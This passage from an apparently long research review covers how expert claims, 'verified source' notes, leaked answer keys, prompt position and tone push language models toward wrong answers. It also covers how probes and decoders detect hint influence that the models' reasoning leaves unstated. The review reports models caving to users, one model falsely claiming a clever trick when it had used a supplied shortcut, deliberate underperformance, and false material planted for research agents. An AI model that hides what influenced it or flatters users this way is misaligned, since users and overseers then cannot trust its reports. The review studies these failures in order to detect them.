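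A model that tracked only the presence of a hint would not do this. But the behavior is not well calibrated, because a first-year medical student presumably does somewhat better than chance on medical questions. These models seem to react to the student's low rank without a sound estimate of what the student knows. Olmo, by contrast, follows everyone, but the physician most.

The method limits these results in two ways. First, Mammen and colleagues read each answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters, before the model had written any reasoning. Their finding that reasoning models are no more resistant to experts therefore applies to answers given without written reasoning. Second, comparisons with the unhinted baseline can be misleading. Qwen 2.5 14B gained 18 points on MedQA when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, which suggests that an extra line of text changes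 the letter probabilities for reasons unrelated to the advice. Comparing the same person's endorsements of right and wrong answers avoids this problem.

Wang and colleagues' *When Truth Is Overridden* (2026), as described in Kumar and Chopra's *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), found instead that stated expertise alone had little effect and that first-person opinions moved models more than third-person ones. This may be compatible with Mammen and colleagues' results. In their data for DeepSeek and Gemma, by far the largest change comes at the last step, from chief resident to physician, even though a chief resident is already a doctor. A study whose levels of expertise did not include such a step could easily find little effect. Grammatical person may matter too, since the experts in Mammen and colleagues' prompts are all third parties, whereas a user who claims expertise is vouching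 for themselves.

A stricter way to isolate the effect of the source is to have two sources contradict each other, as Schuster, Gautam and Markert do in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026). If both hints have the same form, the mere presence of a hint cannot favour either answer. If the experimenter also varies the order of the hints and which answer each source supports, a consistent preference must come from the sources.

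### "Verified" sources and larger models

The experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues described so far used models with about two billion parameters. Kumar and Chopra tested eight larger ones, including the commercial models GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. They asked trivia questions without answer options and added a note saying that a "verified source" gives a particular wrong answer. In seven of the eight models, the note flipped between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right without it. Gemini-3.1-Pro showed no increase in wrong answers.

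Larger models are still influenced by a named source, but these models also respond to how the note describes that source. In all five open models, a hedged suggestion produced the fewest flips and the verified source the most, even though every wording suggested the same wrong answer. The two intermediate wordings did not always fall in the expected order. In most of the eight models, the verified source also had more influence than a user who claimed to be a domain expert. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, for example, the wrong answer became more probable than the right one on 75% of questions when the source endorsed it and on 25% when the user did.

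Kumar and Chopra treat these flips as failures, but following a verified source can be reasonable. On a four-option question, a source that is right 95% of the time justifies overturning a preference of up to 57 to 1 for another answer. That limit is higher if the source's errors are spread over many possible answers, as they may be on open trivia questions. But anyone can write the word "verified" in a prompt, so the model must also judge how far to trust the label. Kumar and Chopra call for a follow-up that measures both the rejection of false claims and the use of correct ones. Without such a test, it is unclear whether Gemini checks the claim or ignores notes of this kind.

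Guo and colleagues always stated the source's reliability and never demonstrated it. A prompt could demonstrate it by showing twenty solved questions with the source's answer to each, where the source was right on only five. A model that makes little of "25%" might still learn from these examples, or it might keep following the source after seeing it fail. Continuing to follow the source would be much stronger evidence of presence tracking than neglecting a stated percentage, because a track record is harder to dismiss as a mere label.

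Labels also matter when a model finds its own sources. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six combinations of language models and automated web research software on misleading material. On average, these systems adopted the material 61.0% of the time when it came from a high-authority source, 57.7% when it came from a medium-authority source and 46.2% when it came from a low-authority source, which is still about three quarters of the high-authority rate. Format made a larger difference. The systems adopted material presented as a research paper 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for material presented as a post. Looking like a paper is at best indirect evidence of reliability, since whoever plants false information can choose the format.

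### How the model uses the source internally

Kumar and Chopra also examined whether the source's identity has a causal role inside the model. For each of three open models, they computed separate average activations over many prompts that attributed a wrong answer to a verified source, to the user or to nobody. Subtracting the average for unattributed answers from the other two gave a "source direction" and a "user direction" in the residual stream. The two were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction.

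Despite this overlap, removing the source direction lowered agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user direction lowered it by at most 11. One explanation is that most of each direction represents the fact that somebody endorsed an answer, and a small remainder represents who did. That would fit the behaviour of the smaller models, which show a large push that is the same for every source and a modest adjustment for who the source is. Kumar and Chopra offer this only as an interpretation, because they did not isolate the shared part.

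A second intervention tested the remainder more directly. Without changing the prompt, the researchers took the difference between source and user activations, removed what the two had in common, and added the result to the activations at the words of the hint. Pushing the activations from "source" towards "user" removed 55% to 61% of the gap in influence between the two, and the opposite push made the user's hint more influential. The three models therefore both record and use information about who gave the hint. But the intervention may also change other things that distinguish the two wordings, such as the tone of an official note, and it does not show whether the models give the source the right weight.

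Mammen and colleagues studied the same issue through writing style. They had correct answers written once in the style of a professor and once in the style of a school pupil, without the text mentioning either, and computed the difference between the activations the two versions produced. Subtracting this difference while a model answered medical questions made a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer less harmful. If the effect is specific to expertise, models represent an expert's title and an expert's prose in partly the same way. But Mammen and colleagues don't report a comparison with subtracting a random vector of the same size, which might also have weakened the hint.

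### Whether the hint is an instruction or a veiled clue

One could object that the Bayesian benchmark rests on a misreading of the conversation. People usually have a reason for reporting their dog's view of a law question. The user may be telling the model what to answer, or playing a game in which the dog is right. A model that follows the hint would then have understood the user, and the dog's knowledge of law would not matter. The disclaimer in Gupta and colleagues' test could be read similarly, because people who say "I'm almost certainly wrong" and then give an answer often think it has a fair chance of being right.

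Some of the reasoning that Guo and colleagues reproduce fits this account. In one response to a hint from the malicious actor, Gemma wrote that it "must adhere to the instruction", and Qwen called the same kind of hint "an instruction to me". Given a dog's opinion on a probability question, Gemma supposed there was "a subtle mathematical context we are missing". Guo and colleagues selected ten responses as illustrations, so the examples show that models sometimes reason this way but not how often.

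Two details of the prompts count against the objection as a general explanation. The hints from the dog, the professor and the malicious actor all end with "What do you think?", which asks for the model's own judgement. The warning about the web excerpt told the models not to follow the excerpt's instructions, yet it removed only 43% to 53% of the shift. If the models had taken in the warning and had been following the hint purely out of obedience, the shift should have disappeared.

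The predictor with 0% accuracy is the hardest case to explain as a veiled clue. Taken literally, the prompt is already useful because it rules out one of the four options, so the model doesn't need to look for a hidden meaning. Yet both Qwen and Gemma still moved towards the option it rules out.

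## Where the hint stands in the prompt and what form it takes

A hint's position in the prompt normally has no bearing on whether the hint is right, so an ideal reasoner would give "The answer is B" the same weight before the question as after it. A hint's format can legitimately matter, because an answer key deserves more trust than a passing remark.

Most studies put the hint in only one position, so they can't show whether position matters. Marioriyad and colleagues always insert it right after the problem. Gupta and colleagues vary how strongly a user suggests an answer, but they insert every version just before the answer instruction. Controlled tests that move an identical hint to a different position are rare, and the clearest one covers a single model.

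### One paragraph in three places

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, put the same paragraph in three places: at the end of the system message (the part that holds standing instructions), at the top of the user's message before the question, and between the answer options and the request for an answer. The paragraph attributed a wrong answer to a professor, the organiser of the session or another participant. One version contained only the claim, such as "The answer is B", and another added a false argument written to be as persuasive as possible. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote a few sentences of reasoning before answering.

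The main test used 300 questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening runs. The hint named the wrong option that the model was most likely to choose. Without a hint, the model got about 1% of these questions wrong. When it got a question wrong with a hint, it nearly always chose the hinted answer, so the error rates below are close to flip rates. The two approximate figures follow from the differences Ni reports.

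| Place of the paragraph | Errors with the claim alone (%) | Errors with a false argument (%) |
|---|---|---|
| End of the system message | 10.9 | about 62 |
| User's message, before the question | about 14 | 67.2 |
| User's message, after the options | 21.7 | 40.4 |

The claim alone raises the error rate most when it comes late in the prompt, whereas the argument raises it most when it comes early. This reversal appeared for every speaker and tone, and again when Ni repeated the test with independently written prompts. The top two rows differ only in which message contains the paragraph, and this changes the error rate by 3 to 6 points. A study that compares a hint in the system message with one placed after the options therefore mostly measures the effect of position.

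The hint's source and correctness stay the same between rows, so weighing its merit cannot explain the differences. A fixed effect of the hint's presence cannot explain them either. Attention heads may retrieve a letter more easily when it is close to the answer. An argument may work better early because each token in these models draws only on earlier tokens, so the argument can affect how the model processes the question and options only if it comes before them. Ni did not test either explanation.

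The argument's large effect shows that the model processes what the added text means. When Ni replaced the argument with everyday sentences of about the same length, on subjects such as morning fog and tomato plants, the error rate was 4 to 7 points lower than with the claim alone, so extra length can't explain why the argument works. But the arguments were all false, so their effect doesn't show that the model judges arguments correctly.

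### Before or after the model has answered

In a conversation, a hint can also come after the model has answered. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate setting, because defending an answer differs from answering a question that already contains a claim.

The benchmark SycEval reported that models cave more often when a user's objection comes before their answer than when it comes after. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that comparison flawed because, in the benchmark's two weaker kinds of objection, only the early version named an answer. They added a late objection that also names an answer and measured how often the model gave that answer.

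With naming held constant, the effect of an objection's timing depended on the model. Early objections had less influence than late ones on Llama-3.1-8B, by 33 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 points on free-form ones, and on Qwen2.5-3B, by 14 points. Qwen3-4B followed early objections more often than late ones on multiple-choice questions, by 20 points, and showed no reliable difference on free-form ones.

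An earlier answer in the conversation can also make a later hint less effective. Ni tested this on 100 questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in only three to five of seven screening runs. When the model's first answer was right, it ended with a wrong answer 27.6% of the time if another participant made a wrong claim, compared with 5.2% without the claim. Showing the model its earlier reasoning and answer before the claim reduced the claim's effect by 22 percentage points. Presenting the same text as another participant's solution reduced it by the same amount, so most of the protection doesn't depend on the text being presented as the model's own.

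The model is also less likely to abandon a wrong answer when it sees its earlier reasoning. A bare claim naming the right option led it to correct 80.2% of its wrong first answers when the prompt left those answers out, but only 23.3% when the prompt included the earlier reasoning. Part of this drop is not specific to the claim, since the model also corrects itself less often without one when it sees its earlier reasoning.

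Arguments still had an effect with that reasoning in view. A correct explanation raised the rate of corrections from 23.3% to 71.4%, while a false argument raised the rate of spoiled right answers from 1.9% to 20.5%. This difference doesn't establish that the model can tell good arguments from bad ones, because the options' starting probabilities weren't matched. The model had answered these questions correctly about half the time during screening, so the right options probably started out more likely than the wrong ones that the false arguments supported.

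### Whether any added text would do

Any text added to a prompt might change a model's answer, even if the text doesn't suggest one. Testing this requires a placebo, a text that resembles the hint but does not point to an option. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues used something close to a placebo, the objection "I think you are wrong are you sure?", both with and without "I think the answer is X" before it.

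On multiple-choice questions, naming X raised the share of answers that matched X by 46 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B, 49 in Llama-3.1-8B and 14 in Qwen3-4B. On free-form questions, it raised the share in Llama by 27 points overall. The increase was about 50 points for the simplest objection but only a few for the strongest two, which already contained an answer in the original benchmark. The effect nearly disappears where the added name is redundant, which is good evidence that the name causes it.

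Some of the increase may come from the measure itself. An objection that names no answer can move the model to any of the other options, and many of those changes would not match X, whereas a named option gives the model a specific answer to switch to. According to Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, Laban and colleagues found that asking "are you sure?", which names no answer, flipped 46% of classifications across ten models and seven tasks.

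Text that neither raises an objection nor endorses an option has much less effect. In the study by De Marez and colleagues, social context without an endorsement flipped fewer than 1% of answers. A hint can still work without an endorsement if it draws attention to one option. Gupta and colleagues tested a hint that states an irrelevant fact about a wrong option without suggesting that the option is correct. The assistant models in their study flipped under all four main hint types, including this one, at rates from 4% to 98% depending on the model and hint type. Following such a hint is close to tracking only the hint's presence, because the text makes no claim about the answer, reliable or unreliable.

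*Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) makes a similar comparison for judgements about images. One kind of hint restated the objects' roles in the question, and another swapped them. Restating the roles had no clear effect on the accuracy of Qwen3 or GPT-4.1-mini. Swapping them lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 10.6 points, while the 2.3-point drop in GPT-4.1-mini could be chance. Qwen3 was therefore reacting to the hint's content rather than to the presence of an extra line of text.

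Even an instruction about the format of the answer can change how often a model gives in. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues took a request to reply with only a letter out of the user's objection and put it in the original question instead. On the same 36 questions, caving rose by 19 points in Qwen2.5-3B and fell by 8 in Qwen3-4B. The two requests differed slightly in wording, so position may not be the only cause. The result is still a reason to be careful when comparing flip rates from studies with different prompts.

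A stricter placebo would keep the rest of the hint but garble the answer letter or name an option that isn't on the list. This literature seems to lack such tests.

### Experts, earlier answers and answer keys

Mirtaheri and Belkin compared three ways of presenting the hinted answer. In the first, an expert indicates the answer. In the second, the prompt contains an earlier reply, attributed to the model, that gives the answer, and the user then asks the model to explain its reasoning. In the third, an XML tag labelled "correct-choice" contains the answer's letter. They tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

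The earlier reply caused the most flips, followed by the expert and then the XML tag. The strength of the claims doesn't explain this order, since the tag labels its letter as the correct choice, which is at least as strong as an expert's indication. The models may have treated the tag as a formatting error or as something they were not supposed to use.

A hint given as the model's earlier reply differs from other hints in its source and also occupies a separate turn. The user's next message treats the answer as settled by asking for an explanation, so a model that defends the answer may simply be doing what the user requested. Ni partly avoided this problem by following every earlier text with a question about whether to keep or change the answer. A worked solution for a wrong option, written in the model's own voice, still raised the error rate without any further hint.

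A hint can also appear in a retrieved passage, which Guo and colleagues tested by putting their hints inside a web page excerpt. On the 200 questions in this test, the dog's opinion shifted Gemma's log-odds by 1.91 when it appeared by itself and by 3.18 inside the excerpt. In Qwen, the excerpt slightly reduced the shift. Putting a dog's opinion on a web page doesn't make it more reliable, so the increase in Gemma is hard to justify.

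Marioriyad and colleagues compared the professor's statement with a note that looks like a leak. The note gives the answer under the heading "RESTRICTED DATA", with a reminder to a research assistant to delete the line before prompting the model. In six of eight combinations of model and problem set, correct hints raised accuracy more when they came from the note than from the professor. On AIME, GPT-4o reached 70.8% with the note and 47.9% with the professor's statement. Relying more on the note could be reasonable, since an answer key that seems to have been left in by accident is probably more reliable than a reported opinion.

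The clearest difference between sources of wrong hints is in Gemini 2.0 Flash on GSM-Hard. Its accuracy was 68.0% without a hint, 44.9% when the professor gave a wrong number and 73.9% when the leaked note did. Right hints from the two sources raised accuracy to similar levels, 89.4% and 87.1%. If each source merely made the model more likely to give the hinted answer by a fixed amount, two sources that help equally when right should do similar damage when wrong. Gemini may have examined the leaked number more critically, or the professor's authority may have made it doubt its own correct calculation. However, this is one model on one dataset, and the pattern doesn't recur everywhere.

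The carrier also affects whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. On the logic problems in UniADILR, GPT-4o and Gemini mentioned the professor in 17% to 47% of outputs and the leaked note in 1% to 3%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found a different pattern in twelve open reasoning models. When one of six kinds of hint had changed their answer, the models mentioned an earlier reply attributed to them least often (35.5%), followed by another person's opinion (53.9%). They mentioned hints based on unethically obtained information more often than either.

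Marioriyad and colleagues count all valid outputs, including those where the hint had no effect, whereas Young counts only outputs where the hint changed the answer. The rates also depend on how the text is classified. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

### Patterns and wrong labels

A hint can point to an answer without anyone stating it, such as when the right option comes first in every worked example. Turpin and colleagues showed that such patterns can influence a model's answers even though its chain of thought never mentions them.

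When the hint is a pattern in the prompt's examples, such as (A) always being the right answer, the model cannot be deferring to a person, because nobody has expressed an opinion. Its behavior is closer to a shortcut, in which it picks up a regularity and applies it to a new question. Whether this is a mistake depends on the examples. If (A) was right in all ten, the pattern is evidence about the eleventh question, though weak evidence compared with solving it. An experimenter could test whether the model weighs this evidence by breaking the pattern in some examples and measuring how much its influence falls.

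The pattern must also be visible to the model. One of Young's hints puts the hinted answer in position (A) without adding any text. A model that sees only one such question has no examples to infer the pattern from. If it changes its answer, it may simply prefer the first option or be sensitive to the options' order.

Gupta and colleagues also put the same question earlier in the prompt with a wrong label, which the model can copy without inferring a rule. They found that, in several models, mostly the same attention heads carry this hint and a user's stated opinion. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the same heads carry an opinion however it is phrased, as long as it states which answer is preferred.

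### Hints that the model has to work out

A model can use the hint "the answer is B" by copying the letter. Marioriyad and colleagues made copying impossible in some prompts by having the professor give an arithmetic expression instead of a number. The expression had two or four operators, and the prompt did not show its value. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with acknowledgement in brackets, for hints attributed to the professor. As before, both figures cover only outputs in the required format.

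| Problems, model | No hint | Right: number | Right: 2 operators | Right: 4 operators | Wrong: number | Wrong: 2 operators | Wrong: 4 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-4o | 18 | 48 (4) | 26 (14) | 24 (13) | 19 (2) | 11 (11) | 17 (15) |
| AIME, Gemini | 68 | 94 (0) | 75 (78) | 74 (76) | 63 (26) | 59 (69) | 55 (75) |
| GSM-Hard, GPT-4o | 68 | 74 (0) | 70 (26) | 71 (39) | 73 (0) | 52 (21) | 40 (39) |
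| GSM-Hard, Gemini | 68 | 89 (11) | 84 (92) | 85 (89) | 45 (63) | 31 (89) | 30 (93) |
| MATH-500, GPT-4o | 79 | 86 (0) | 83 (7) | 85 (15) | 76 (1) | 82 (3) | 81 (12) |
| MATH-500, Gemini | 92 | 97 (2) | 96 (87) | 93 (86) | 88 (48) | 82 (87) | 84 (92) |

Correct expressions help less than correct numbers, especially on AIME. A model may ignore the expression or miscalculate its value. Wrong expressions leave accuracy lower than wrong numbers do in five of the six rows. The largest difference is for GPT-4o on GSM-Hard, where a plainly stated wrong number doesn't reduce accuracy but a wrong expression with four operators cuts it from 68% to 40%. Nearly all outputs in that row had the required format, so invalid answers can't explain the drop.

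In most rows, wrong expressions do more damage than wrong numbers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if working out a hint also led the model to check it. The expressions may do more damage because the model has to evaluate them in its chain of thought, where the results look like its own reasoning. On MATH-500, where GPT-4o seldom mentions the wrong expressions, they do no damage.

Equation hints require the model to process meaning, but only to work out which answer the professor favours. The model can calculate the value of an expression perfectly without considering whether the professor is right. These hints therefore rule out simple copying but not presence tracking.

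Acknowledgement rates for expressions may be high because the model has to work out the hint, rather than because it is more open about the hint's influence. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the reasoning mentioned or engaged with the hint, and a model that evaluates the expression in writing has engaged with it.

When the hint is a plain number, how often Gemini acknowledges it depends on whether the number is correct. On GSM-Hard, it mentions 63% of wrong numbers and 11% of right ones, although the wording is otherwise identical. It may notice that the professor's number conflicts with its own result, but its accuracy still falls.

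### The same dialogue with and without chat roles

A hint's influence can also depend on text elsewhere in the prompt that is unrelated to the question. Gupta and colleagues studied base models, which have not been instruction-tuned. They put eight turns of ordinary dialogue before a question with a hint. In one version of the prompt, chat-format markers assigned each turn to the user or the assistant. In the other, the same text appeared as plain question-and-answer pairs.

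To compare the two kinds of introduction fairly, the researchers used only items that a model answered correctly with both when there was no hint. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B flipped on 46% of these items with chat roles and on none without them. The figures for the base version of Gemma-2-2b were 17% and 0%.

The hint is the same in both versions, so neither its presence nor its merit explains the difference. Perhaps the chat roles make the model continue the text as an assistant would, and assistants in its training text often go along with users. In the same paper, fine-tuning on a few hundred ordinary assistant examples has a similar effect.

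The percentages come from a small comparison that Gupta and colleagues did not plan in advance. It covers 41 items in Llama and 42 in Gemma, each set drawn from only eleven distinct questions. They also tried chat turns in which a user states a wrong fact, and these produced no flips. But when the hint was introduced this way, the model almost never gave either the right answer or the hinted one, so the test can't show whether the role markers are enough by themselves. Base models don't need chat markers to follow hints, since most of those in the study did so in plain text.

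### Tone and framing

The user's tone can also change how far a model follows an opinion, though not always in the expected direction. In Ni's experiment, replacing a hedged claim with an assertive one raised the error rate by 16 points when the claim stood alone and by 27 points when a false argument followed it. This could be a response to content, since people who sound certain are often better informed. The difference was larger when the speaker and position changed too. The error rate was 6.6% when a hedged note from another participant came after the options, and 90.0% when an assertive note from the organiser, with a false argument, came before the question.

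*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that confidence had the opposite effect when users asked for a judgement. In tests of 106 models, users' opinions were followed by short tag questions, such as "right?" and "maybe?", and the models agreed more when the user sounded unsure. The models may have learned to distrust leading questions, but they did not consistently discount the user's wishes, since they agreed with the same preference when it was stated without the tag.

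In that study, the models looked mostly resistant to the user's view with one wording of the neutral, unhinted question, and balanced with another. An effect measured against a single baseline can therefore change when the researcher rewords the baseline question, even if the hint stays the same.

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, examined framing more broadly by presenting the same situation to nine open models in eight ways. One version was neutral, and five expressed confidence, uncertainty, distress, a wish for reassurance or the agreement of others. The last two used a counter-framing and an instruction to judge independently. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made the models side with the user more. Distress may call for a gentler tone, but it is not evidence that the user was right in a quarrel. The counter-framing and the instruction tended to make the models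 side with the user less.

Huang and colleagues measure sensitivity by comparing every pair of the eight versions and taking the share of pairs in which the model sides with the user in one version but not the other. If it sides with the user in four versions, 16 of the 28 pairs differ, which gives the maximum score of about 0.57. A low score means only that framing makes little difference. A completely sycophantic model, which always sides with the user, scores zero.

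*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports the largest framing effect. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to agree or disagree with opposite statements in separate prompts, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats". On seven topics where the model tended to accept both sides, it agreed 93% of the time when the prompt told it to act as a friend in casual conversation and introduced the statement with "I think". Agreement fell to about 5% with a neutral prompt and 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment.

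Those figures probably overstate the effect of tone alone. Buchan chose the seven topics because agreement was high under the casual prompt, so agreement was likely to fall somewhat under any other prompt. The neutral prompt also dropped the words "I think", which removed the user's opinion along with the casual setting.

On settled facts, the casual friend was much harder to sway, accepting false statements such as "The Earth is flat" less than 6% of the time and true ones between 55% and 100% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean the model checked the user's claim, because a push of the same strength toward any claim would still leave a very unlikely answer unlikely.

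## What the internal state records: that there is a hint, and which answer it names

When a model gives the same answer with and without a hint, its output doesn't show whether it registered the hint. The hinted letter may have reached the tokens where the answer forms but been outweighed there, or it may never have reached them. A probe can distinguish these cases because it tests for the letter in the residual stream, whatever the model answers.

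### Recovering the hinted letter

Mirtaheri and Belkin ran this test on a large scale. They took questions from MMLU, AQuA (algebra problems), ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning). ARC-Challenge supplied 800 questions for training probes and 200 for testing them, and the other collections supplied 3,200 and 800. Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B answered each question several times, with the hint pointing to each option in turn and in each of three formats (the expert, the earlier reply and the XML tag). They saved the residual stream at up to sixteen layers, from just before the first word of reasoning to the last word.

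Hinting at every option removes a shortcut for the probe. If the hints named only wrong options, the probe could beat chance by reading which answer the model represents as correct and ruling it out. Every prompt contains all the letters as option labels, so detecting that the letter B occurs doesn't help either. The probe must find the letter that the hint singles out. The hints aren't perfectly balanced across options, because for the expert and XML tag hints Mirtaheri and Belkin dropped responses whose reasoning contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata" in order to study cases where the model doesn't mention the hint.

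Their probe, a Recursive Feature Machine, classifies a new vector of activations by comparing it with each training example, giving nearer examples more influence. An example's similarity to the new vector is exp(−d/L), where d is the distance between them and L sets how quickly similarity fades. After each round of fitting, the probe finds which changes in the activations would alter its predictions most and stretches the distance measure in those directions, so that differences relevant to the label count for more. After ten rounds, it can pick up patterns that a linear probe misses, because a linear probe can only add up activations with fixed weights. But a more flexible probe can also do more of the computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence about what the model has already computed.

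At the last token of the reasoning, the probe recovered the hinted letter more than 86% of the time in Qwen and Gemma, for every benchmark and hint type. Guessing would succeed 20% or 25% of the time, depending on the number of options. Accuracy was lower in Llama but still well above chance.

Mirtaheri and Belkin report that the probe's accuracy was also high when the model's answer did not follow the hint. A probe that only read the model's answer would fail in these cases, though it would do well on the others, where the answer is often the hinted letter. A model can therefore reject a hint while its activations still record which answer the hint named.

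In one example, Mirtaheri and Belkin used a probe to track the hinted letter in Qwen's internal state as it reasoned through MMLU questions with the expert's hint. At layer 20, the probe's accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 at the end. They suggest that the model re-engages with the hinted option as it approaches its answer.

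The model still has access to the hint during the dip in the middle, because attention heads can retrieve the option letter from the prompt at any time. The probe reads only the current token, and that letter is of little use in the middle of a sentence about Saturn's rotation.

The rise at the end may also occur because a model that is about to write a letter gathers every prominent letter in the prompt, including letters it won't use. A researcher could test this by adding an irrelevant letter, for example by stating that the question comes from "booklet B". If a probe recovered that letter equally well at the end, the rise would reflect this general tendency rather than a return to the expert's advice.

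These probes show that the models record which answer the hint names, and therefore that there is a hint. Testing whether the models also record that the hinted answer is wrong requires probes trained on different labels.

### Predicting whether the hint will change the answer

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained other probes to predict flips from the activations just before the model starts to reason. They scored the probes by AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen flip a higher score than a randomly chosen non-flip. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82 across models, benchmarks and hint types. These activations therefore contain information about whether the hint will succeed, but too little to predict individual cases reliably.

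The labels in this experiment record whether a hint influenced the model's answer, regardless of whether the hint was correct. The probe therefore learns to treat a flip from Jupiter to Saturn and a flip from Saturn to Jupiter alike. Even a probe that predicted every flip would not show that the model had any estimate of the hint's correctness. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether models process correct hints differently from misleading ones.

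A hint can also influence a model without changing its answer. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, count an example as influenced if the hint raises the probability of the hinted answer by more than 0.1. They trained linear probes to detect this influence in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, using MMLU questions that came with a wrong answer suggested. The probes classified 38% of Llama's responses as influenced, 39% of Gemma's and 14% of Qwen's. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 29% of those Llama responses and 23% of those Gemma responses.

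Because the threshold of 0.1 applies to raw probabilities, the same log-odds shift can count as influence for one answer but not for another. A shift of 2, for example, counts if the hinted answer starts at 30%, but not if it starts at 1%, because it then rises to only 7%. A probe can therefore do well on these labels by reading how plausible the hinted answer was to begin with.

The paper is also unclear about where the probe was applied. The main text places it at the last token of the hint, before the model has reasoned, but the appendix places it at the answer letter in the model's output. The appendix is probably right, since Hong and colleagues excluded outputs without an answer letter. In that case, the model had already chosen its answer, and the probe may only have needed to compare that choice with the hint.

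In 93% to 96% of cases, the probe's classification matched the simple test of whether the answer had flipped. Hong and colleagues caution that this agreement is not independent evidence, because they trained the probe with flips as the label. That description of the label conflicts with the 0.1 threshold given elsewhere in the paper.

Hong and colleagues also used such a probe to train models, so its errors could affect what those models learn to say. They rewarded a model for acknowledging a hint in its chain of thought if the probe classified the hint as influential, and for not mentioning the hint if the probe classified it as having no influence. The most common change in Qwen was that it stopped acknowledging hints the probe had classified as having no influence. If the probe had missed a real influence, this training would have taught the model to leave out a true statement.

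Some of those acknowledgements also helped users. The model that judged the reasoning counted "your initial thought of (D) is incorrect" as an acknowledgement, so the training may have discouraged Qwen from telling users why their suggestion was wrong.

### Decoders that describe the hint in words

A probe returns only a score or a label, but researchers can train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for Llama-3.1-8B. An encoder reduces the activations at each token to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, a fine-tuned copy of Llama, receives these concepts and a question and writes an answer. The researchers first trained the two parts to predict how web texts continue, then fine-tuned the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about its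 users.

To test whether the decoder could reveal the use of a hint, the researchers asked Llama for prime numbers between the 9,950th and the 9,999th. Llama could not name them unaided, but it answered correctly when the prompt included a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer. When asked whether it had used any shortcuts, it tended to say it had used a clever mathematical trick. Given the activations from the user's message and a similar question, the decoder revealed the hint much more often than Llama did, in one response writing that the assistant was "using a top-secret shortcut". The decoder worked best when the researchers removed its limit of 16 concepts. With the limit, it had more than trivial success only after the longest training they tried.

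Llama's activations contained information that was missing from its account of itself. However, the test doesn't show whether the decoder detected Llama's use of the hint or only the hint's presence. The activations came from the message that contained the hint, before Llama had answered, and Llama went on to use the hint in every case. A decoder that only reported a shortcut in the prompt would have scored just as well. A better test would include cases where Llama ignores the same kind of shortcut, for instance because it can answer the question itself and the shortcut gives an absurd number.

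Llama's false account also has more than one possible explanation. The prompt called the shortcut top secret, so Llama may have been complying with a request for secrecy.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gives a more general reason to doubt decoders, the methods that turn activations into words. On tasks that involved extracting features of a text, a language model that received only the text did as well as decoders or better, so the activations added nothing that the prompt didn't already supply. In the prime-number test, a model that read only the user's message would presumably have found the shortcut too, so a decoder's success on that test is weak evidence of insight into Llama's reasoning.

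A decoder's failure to mention a hint is not good evidence either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what activations contain from what a decoder can put into words, and finds that fine-tuned decoders can have blind spots for particular concepts.

### Whether the probe reads the hint's words

Several results from outside the study of hints suggest that probes often rely on words that give a behaviour away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 workshop paper, covers probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Removing such text, whether in a system prompt or a chain of thought, lowered the probes' AUC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever writing about it. Probes scored 0.58 on the model trained for bias and 0.51 on the one trained for sandbagging,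 compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. This is far worse than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5, and means that the probes usually scored benign requests as more malicious than the malicious ones.

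This problem affects the hint studies to different degrees. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate probe for each combination of model, benchmark and hint type. Within each combination, the hints in flips and non-flips differ only in the letter, so wording alone can't explain an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. When a study pools different kinds of prompts, differences between them could explain a probe's accuracy. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes separated three supposed types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B with 100% accuracy, but that accuracy fell to chance after controls for question source, number of options and response length.

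Pooling affects *Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal*, an informal study of two OLMo reasoning models. Its author warns that the write-up was "extremely rushed" and that the AI model used to prepare it tends to overstate results. The study trained linear probes on prompts and responses that Young had collected. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model on difficult science questions, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted flips with an AUC of 0.849.

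However, this figure combines six kinds of hint that differ greatly in strength. The table shows how often each kind flipped the answer in the test set.

| Hint | Flips (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 81.8 |
| Answer expected by an automated grader | 63.6 |
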